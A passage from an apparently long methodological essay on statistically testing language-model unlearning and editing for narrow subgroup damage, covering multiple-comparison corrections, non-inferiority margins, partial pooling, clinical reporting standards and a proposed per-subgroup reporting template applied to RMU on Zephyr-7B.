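Kotawala found that two models next to each other in a ranking differed by 6.6 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Detecting that gap would take 432 questions if they were treated as independent. Allowing for this correlation within the 14 subject categories raised the number to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains, because a few subjects accounted for most of the gap. Such an increase makes it harder to rank models, but in a comparison of one model before and after unlearning, it is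 a sign that the average hides a narrow change.

### Testing many subgroups at once

If an intervention has no effect and a tester checks all 57 MMLU subjects at the 5% level, about three will look significant by chance. If the subjects are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{57} \approx 95\%$.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 57 subjects, each p-value would have to be below 0.0009, and the number of questions needed per subject would rise from 155 to 344. With eight subgroups, each would need 253 questions.

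Holm's method gives the same protection against any false alarm as Bonferroni but is less strict. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead controls the expected share of false alarms among the subgroups it flags. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and flags the first $k$. Suppose five subgroups have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.20. Bonferroni flags two of them, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg four.

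Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening, where a false alarm only leads to another round of questions. Holm is better for a final claim that an intervention damaged particular topics. But every correction makes real damage harder to detect, so a developer could hide a loss by adding a hundred irrelevant subgroups to the table. The tester should fix the list of subgroups in advance and, for the few where a failure would be dangerous, use enough questions to detect damage even after the correction.

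### Why the worst subgroup looks worse than it is

Suppose each of 57 subjects has 100 questions, and an edit switches 20% of the answers in each subject between right and wrong, with losses and gains balanced on average. The standard error of each subject's change is 4.5 points. The largest of 57 such errors averages about 2.3 standard errors, so the worst subject will appear to have lost about 10 points although the edit harmed none of them.

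The same bias affects any summary that reports an extreme value, such as the worst calibration bin in *KAISEN*. It is larger when there are more subgroups and when they are smaller. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the largest leakage among three forget sets. If the true values are equal, the bias in that maximum is less than one standard error.

The tester can estimate how large a worst loss chance alone would produce by shuffling the subject labels. Each question keeps its two results, one from each model, but moves to a random subject. The tester repeats the shuffle several thousand times and records the worst subject loss each time. If the actual worst loss is larger than 95% of these, chance is an unlikely explanation, and no further correction for the number of subjects is necessary. The size of the loss is still probably an overestimate, and new questions on that subject give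 a fairer figure.

### When "no significant difference" proves little

Suppose a tester gives both models 40 questions on vaccine storage, and the changed model loses six correct answers and gains two. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.16. A developer might truthfully report no significant loss, but the 95% interval runs from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 24. Smaller tests are more likely to find no significant loss, so treating that finding as reassurance gives developers an incentive to test less.

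A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before testing, the developer names the largest acceptable loss, called the margin $\Delta$. The starting assumption is that the loss is at least that large, and the developer has to reject it. In practice, the whole 95% interval for the loss has to lie below $\Delta$. If the intervention truly does no net harm, the number of shared questions needed for 80% power is

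$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(a+b)}{\Delta^2}$$

If 10% of results change, a subgroup needs 314 questions for a margin of 5 points and about 1,960 for a margin of 2 points. The 166 virology questions in MMLU could support a margin of about 7 points at best.

Setting the margin requires a judgment about harm, which statistics can't supply. A five-point loss may be acceptable for film trivia but far too large for drug doses. A margin also keeps very large tests from flagging losses that are statistically significant but too small to matter. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), for example, compares prompts for classifying scanned documents and can detect differences of about 0.35 points because it uses 38,377 documents.

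For knowledge that the developer meant to remove, the developer has to show instead that accuracy is below some ceiling. If a model answers none of $n$ free-response questions correctly, the 95% upper limit on its accuracy is about $3/n$, so ruling out accuracy above 1% takes about 300 questions with no right answers. On four-option questions, guessing gives 25% accuracy, so showing that a model which only guesses is below 30% takes around 640 questions.

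### Confirming a subgroup on the data that revealed it

Ten yes-or-no attributes form 1,024 combinations. If each has enough questions to test, about 50 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. If a subgroup looks damaged only by chance, testing it again on the same questions will repeat the false result.

Even a real loss looks larger than it is in the data used to find it. Suppose a topic has 40 questions, eight results change, and the true loss is 5 points. McNemar's test becomes significant only if at least seven of the eight changes are losses, which is an apparent loss of at least 15 points. Anyone who reports the topic because it was significant will therefore overstate the loss at least threefold. A follow-up test designed to detect the apparent loss would have too few questions, so the tester should plan it around the smallest loss that would matter.

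New questions must also differ in substance from the earlier ones. Qiu first split the mathematics templates into two sets separately at each of three difficulty levels. No template was in both sets, but all three levels came from the same 100 original problems, so in every split at least 28 originals had versions on both sides. Splitting by original problem removed the overlap but barely changed the results for ordinary accuracy here. Overlap matters more in tests for erased facts. If the confirmation set includes a rewording of the question that revealed the loss, the model will probably fail it too, even if the rest of the topic is intact.

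### Borrowing strength from related subgroups

When a tester has dozens of small subgroups, partial pooling can reduce the noise by moving each result towards the average of the group. If subgroup $g$ has an observed loss $x_g$ with standard error $\sigma_g$, and the average loss is $\bar{x}$, the pooled estimate is

$$\hat{x}_g = w_g x_g + (1-w_g)\,\bar{x}, \qquad w_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_g^2}$$

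where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true losses between subgroups. A subgroup with many questions mostly keeps its own result, while one with few moves close to the average. This corrects much of the exaggeration in the worst score. NIST's report uses a related technique, generalized linear mixed models, on 22 language models. It found narrower intervals than simple averages give, at the price of more assumptions about the data.

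Pooling usually assumes that the true losses follow a bell curve, and narrow damage violates that assumption. Zephyr's virology score fell by 29.5 points while its MMLU average fell by 1.5. If the true losses in the other subjects have a standard deviation of 3 points and the virology loss has a standard error of 4.5, then $w_g$ is 0.31 and the pooled estimate of the virology loss is only about 10 points. Including virology when estimating the standard deviation would raise the pooled estimate to about 16 points, still little more than half of the observed loss.

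Partial pooling is therefore useful when an intervention does mild damage to many topics, but risky when it may have wiped out a single topic. A tester can reduce the risk by pooling virology only with other topics close to the forget set, or by replacing the bell curve with a distribution that allows occasional extreme losses. The tester should still report the unpooled results alongside the pooled ones.

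### Comparing one subgroup with another

With enough questions, an evaluator can measure the gap between two subgroups precisely, but that doesn't explain the gap. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will generally score differently on different groups. Suppose every patient at one clinic has a disease risk of either 10% or 90%, and every patient at another has a risk of either 40% or 60%. A model that knows each patient's exact risk will be right 90% of the time at the first clinic and 60% at the second, and a better model can't close this gap because it comes from the difference in the patients' risks.

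Equal scores don't prove fairness either, since the model may be doing badly on the group whose cases are easier. The comparison may also be invalid if the data are a biased selection, and more data of the same kind won't fix that. For example, doctors may test one group less often, so that more of its sick patients are missing from the records.

For data without such selection, Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled evaluation. The tester picks a variable that might explain the gap, such as age, and reweights the whole population to match the subgroup's mix of ages. The statistic

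$$T_a = \text{score on subgroup } a - \text{reweighted score on everyone}$$

is near zero if age accounts for the difference. They tried this on US census records, with race and ethnicity as the subgroups. The recorded characteristics explained much of the gap between groups in predicting who earns over \$50,000, but generally not the gap in predicting who has public health insurance.

$T_a$ can be near zero even when the model performs badly for a group. This happens, for example, when the model predicts badly for all old people and the group has many old people. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using the controlled figure alongside the ordinary subgroup scores.

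Comparing a changed model with its original avoids some of these problems, but they return when a tester compares losses between two topics. A topic on which the original model was often nearly tied between choices will lose more answers under any change to the weights. A tester could adapt the controlled evaluation by reweighting all the questions to match the topic's mix of original confidence levels. If virology still loses far more answers than equally uncertain questions on other subjects, near-ties can't explain the loss.

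## What a stratified report should contain

Medicine has standards for reporting how well a model works on different groups of patients. They are a good starting point for language models, although researchers often ignore them and they were not written for unlearning or editing.

### What clinical standards ask for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that every study of a model that predicts a diagnosis or a later outcome should report. Two of these are performance with confidence intervals, including for any key subgroups, and a justification of the sample size. Each study's researchers decide which subgroups are key, so a pneumothorax study that split its results by age and sex could comply without mentioning chest drains. The shorter checklist for abstracts includes performance with confidence intervals but not subgroups.

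Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) present the STANDING Together recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*. They want developers to name in advance the groups that a product might serve badly. Developers should then report each group's score and its uncertainty next to the overall score, and look for low-scoring groups they hadn't expected. If they have no data on a group, they should explain that.

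In 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* introduced CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the general checklist for randomised trials. Under the most relevant item, trial reports should describe any analysis of the model's errors or justify not doing one. A table of subgroup scores would count as such an analysis under Kale and colleagues' definition, but CONSORT-AI doesn't require that table.

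The US FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has an appendix on validating performance and an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model does and how well it works. It is nonbinding and was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is a top priority for the agency for the next 12 months, along with drafting advice on generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate generative devices before and after they reach the market.

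Trial reports often fall short of the error-analysis item. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, checked 74 reports of trials in which patients, clinicians or members of the public used generative AI for a medical purpose. Only 27 reports fully met the item, and only nine cited CONSORT-AI. The test was strict, since a report that described an error analysis also had to cover how the researchers found errors, what the errors implied and how to reduce the risk. An earlier review of 65 AI trials found a median adherence of 90% across the whole checklist, but that high median hid a specific failure, because trials often left out the same few items, including error analysis. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* found the same gap in 35 trials.

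There is less evidence about TRIPOD+AI. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* reviewed nine studies of breast cancer pathology reports, of which one fully described its approach to fairness and six didn't mention fairness. *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies* found high compliance among cancer studies, all of which described their data sources, eligibility criteria and outcomes, but a study can describe these without scoring any subgroup separately.

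### What unlearning and editing papers publish

Researchers who work on unlearning and editing mostly decide for themselves what to report. Das and Roy's LOCUS paper gives one number for retained ability in the main table and the five benchmark scores it summarizes in an appendix, which is more than many papers offer. But it reports MMLU as a single score, so readers can't tell which subjects account for the 2.5-point drop on Qwen3-8B, equivalent to about 350 fewer correct answers on the full test.

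The error bars also understate the uncertainty. They show how much the scores varied over three random seeds, and Das and Roy state that the bars exclude uncertainty from the test questions. The held-out test fifth of WMDP contains about 255 biology questions. At the reported accuracy of 37.8%, the standard error from the questions alone is 3.0 points, more than three times the published ±0.9.

Das and Roy checked whether removing one hazardous subject damages the others. After they removed biology, cybersecurity accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 61.2% and chemistry accuracy from 59.9% to 59.3%. This is good evidence that the method doesn't damage all technical knowledge, but weak evidence about harmless virology, which is much closer to the target than cybersecurity is.

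*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed example from editing. The method stops a model from reciting passages by changing what a few of its neurons contribute. The researchers generate 21 continuations for each passage with different decoding methods, and count the passage as recoverable if any continuation comes close to the original. In OLMo-7B, 24.45% of 634 passages remained recoverable, compared with 32.02% for the closest earlier method. Passages that the method failed to edit stay in the total, so skipping hard cases can't improve the score.

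They also test side effects at three distances from the edit. Suppose an edit stops the model from continuing the first line of *Pride and Prejudice* with the word "single". The nearest test checks whether the model can still write "single" in other sentences where it belongs. The next measures changes in its predictions on random text, and the last uses general benchmarks. One weakness is that the researchers had already used 240 of the 634 passages to develop the method.

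Other recent papers range from the distance tiers of Peleg and colleagues to the single MMLU average in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*.

### A proposed template

The following template is this reference's own proposal, and no standards body has adopted it. A developer would fill it in for each unlearned or edited model:

1. The intended change and its boundary, with sample questions that the model should and shouldn't still be able to answer.
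2. The subgroups, in a list dated before the intervention. Subgroups that testers discover later go in a separate list.
3. The scores of the original and changed models on each subgroup, with the number of questions and confidence intervals.
4. The number of answers lost and gained in each subgroup.
5. The worst subgroup on each side, meaning the targeted one with the highest remaining score and the benign one with the largest loss. Testers should confirm both on new questions.
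6. Results by grade of difficulty, such as partial and full exploits in the tests of Opus 5, or choosing a letter and writing out the answer.
7. What nobody tested, including languages and uses that the developer expects.
8. The limits that the developer set before testing, both for the loss on each benign subgroup and for the score on each targeted one.

For a capability withheld during training, the third and fourth items need a comparison model. If the developer never trained one, the report should say so.

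Papers sometimes include half of the last item. Das and Roy, for example, chose their settings by a rule fixed in advance. Among the settings that achieved at least 90% of the greatest forgetting, they took the one that retained the most general ability. This rule sets a minimum amount of forgetting but doesn't limit the damage to general ability.

### The template filled in for RMU

The tables below apply the template to Zephyr-7B. The four MMLU rows are for CUT, the early version of RMU, and the last row is for the later RMU model in which Ko, Just and colleagues found knowledge holes. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published scores and the number of questions, and a dash means neither paper gives the figure.

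| Subgroup | Should the model keep it? | Questions | Original | Changed | Lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all topics | No | 1,273 | 63.7% (61.0–66.3) | Near guessing | – |
| WMDP biology, topic by topic | No | – | – | – | – |
| MMLU virology | Yes | 166 | 52.4% (44.8–59.9) | 22.9% (17.2–29.9) | – |
| MMLU college biology | Yes | 144 | 65.3% (57.2–72.6) | 64.6% (56.5–71.9) | – |
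| MMLU college computer science | Yes | 100 | 50.0% (40.4–59.6) | 47.0% (37.5–56.7) | – |
| MMLU computer security | Yes | 100 | 63.0% (53.2–71.8) | 50.0% (40.4–59.6) | – |
| Harmless questions near the forget set, share of worthless answers | Yes | 105 | 0% (0–3.5) | 45.7% (36.5–55.2) | 48 / 0 |

| Other items | Published information |
|---|---|
| Intended change and boundary | Remove hazardous knowledge and expert virology, keep general biology |
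| Subgroups fixed beforehand | – |
| Worst targeted subgroup | – |
| Worst benign subgroup | Virology, down 29.5 points, among four MMLU subjects |
| Grades of difficulty for targeted knowledge | – |
| What nobody tested | Directly dangerous knowledge, for which WMDP uses proxy questions |
| Limits set before testing | – |

The missing counts of lost and gained answers matter because very different changes can produce the same scores. In virology, the model went from 87 right answers to 38. It may have lost 49 and gained none, or lost all 87 and gained 38 others. In college biology, the net loss is one answer, but the model could have lost anywhere from one to 51. Computer security fell from 63 right answers to 50. That fall is significant under McNemar's test if the model lost 28 answers or fewer, but not if it lost more, so the published scores can't show whether it is significant.

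The table gives even less detail on the targeted side. If the model had kept all its knowledge of one hazardous topic, covering 50 of the 1,273 biology questions, the average would have been only 1.5 points higher, and the table would not show that the topic had survived.

Most of these blanks could still be filled with little effort. The RMU model and both benchmarks are public, so anyone with a suitable computer could run the two models again and save the individual answers. However, it is too late to set the subgroups and limits in advance.

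### Weighing unequal harms

The limits should differ between subgroups, because a wrong answer about a vaccine dose is worse than one about viral taxonomy. Medicine has a standard way to weigh unequal errors, called net benefit. For a group $g$ of $n_g$ people, it is

$$\text{NB}_g = \frac{TP_g}{n_g} - \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{FP_g}{n_g}$$

$TP_g$ is the number of ill people the model flags, $FP_g$ is the number of false alarms, and $t$ is the lowest risk at which a doctor would act. If doctors act at a risk of 10%, a false alarm counts for one ninth as much as a detected illness.

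*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting this kind of clinical value separately for each demographic group. It tries the approach on a model that selects people for a diabetes prevention programme and another that selects people for lung cancer scans. It criticizes other fairness methods because they often make a model worse for the group it served well rather than improving it for the other group.

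In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and the model raises 90 false alarms in each group. In A, 100 people are ill and the model finds 80 of them. In B, 20 are ill and the model finds 18. Sensitivity is higher in B (90% against 80%), but the net benefit is 70 detected illnesses per thousand people in A and only eight in B. Lowering B's sensitivity to 80% would make sensitivity equal, but the model would miss two more ill people in B and nobody in A would benefit.

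A developer could weigh a language model's benign losses in a similar way, by how often users ask about a topic and how much harm an error does. Suppose users ask 10,000 questions a month about vaccines and 100,000 about films. If accuracy falls by 12 points on vaccines and five points on films, the model makes 1,200 more errors about vaccines and 5,000 more about films each month. If an error about vaccines is 100 times as harmful as one about films, the vaccine loss is still 24 times as serious.

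The weight of 100 is a judgment, so the developer should publish it next to the subgroup scores. Adding all the topics into one total would also let gains on some topics cancel losses on others again.

I would not extend this method to the targeted knowledge, where a fixed ceiling for each subgroup is safer. Nobody knows how many users would misuse an answer about pathogens that remains after unlearning, or how often they would succeed, so a developer could pick guesses that justify almost any trade-off.

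### Objections to the template

A full report on eight subgroups needs 2,024 questions, because detecting a ten-point fall takes 253 in each. At WMDP's cost of roughly \$55 a question, a new set of similar quality would cost around \$110,000. A company that sells a leading model can afford that, but most university groups can't. They can still count lost and gained answers and list the scores for all 57 MMLU subjects, which takes almost no extra work because they have already run the test. If they also publish the model's answer to every question, other researchers can test subgroups that the original team didn't consider.

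Developers may also tune their models to the listed subgroups. This is partly desirable, since if a developer adds vaccine questions to the retain set and the resulting model knows about vaccines, that fixes a real problem. It becomes a problem when the model only learns the test questions, or when the damage moves to topics that aren't on the list. Something like this shift in damage happened on Ministral, where gradient difference did more damage to the tiers that the retain set left out.

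Private test sets address the first problem. An outside evaluator keeps the questions and publishes only a sample, so others can judge their quality. Rotating the subgroups helps with the second. Suppose an evaluator has 40 benign subgroups and draws ten at random for each new model. If the developer has damaged four of the 40, the draw will include at least one of them about 70% of the time. The drawback is that successive models get different tests, so a few subgroups should stay the same every time.

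People will disagree about who should choose the subgroups. Alderman and colleagues suggest drawing on published evidence, experts in the field, people with relevant experience and the data itself, and they accept that no single source will be complete. Even a large panel can be unbalanced. In the second survey round for TRIPOD+AI, 70 of the 200 participants came from the United Kingdom and one came from Africa. A workable rule would be to let outsiders nominate subgroups before testing and to publish the reason for each rejection. Some topics, such as laboratory methods for altering viruses, will still be disputed, and the report can give their scores without calling the result a success or a failure.

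The hardest objection to answer is that a detailed report could help someone misuse the model. That person could learn what to ask from a table showing that the model can no longer answer most virology questions but can still explain how to produce toxins. Developers should therefore give the full table of targeted subgroups only to evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute. The public version could contain the number of targeted subgroups, the highest remaining score without the topic's name, and whether every score was below its ceiling. Publishing the average instead would be a mistake, because it could hide the remaining capability from the public while a persistent attacker found it by trial and error.

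The STANDING Together recommendations are a partial precedent, since they allow dataset curators to publish only group totals when individual records could endanger the people described. But secrecy also lets a developer hide an embarrassing failure, so the evaluator should state publicly whether it received the complete results. Withholding scores achieves little for a model with public weights, since anyone can run the tests. It isn't always necessary for closed models either. Anthropic, for example, already publishes how often Opus 5 completes an exploit. Scores for benign subgroups should always be public. A nurse needs to know if a model has become unreliable on vaccines, and that information is of little use to an attacker.
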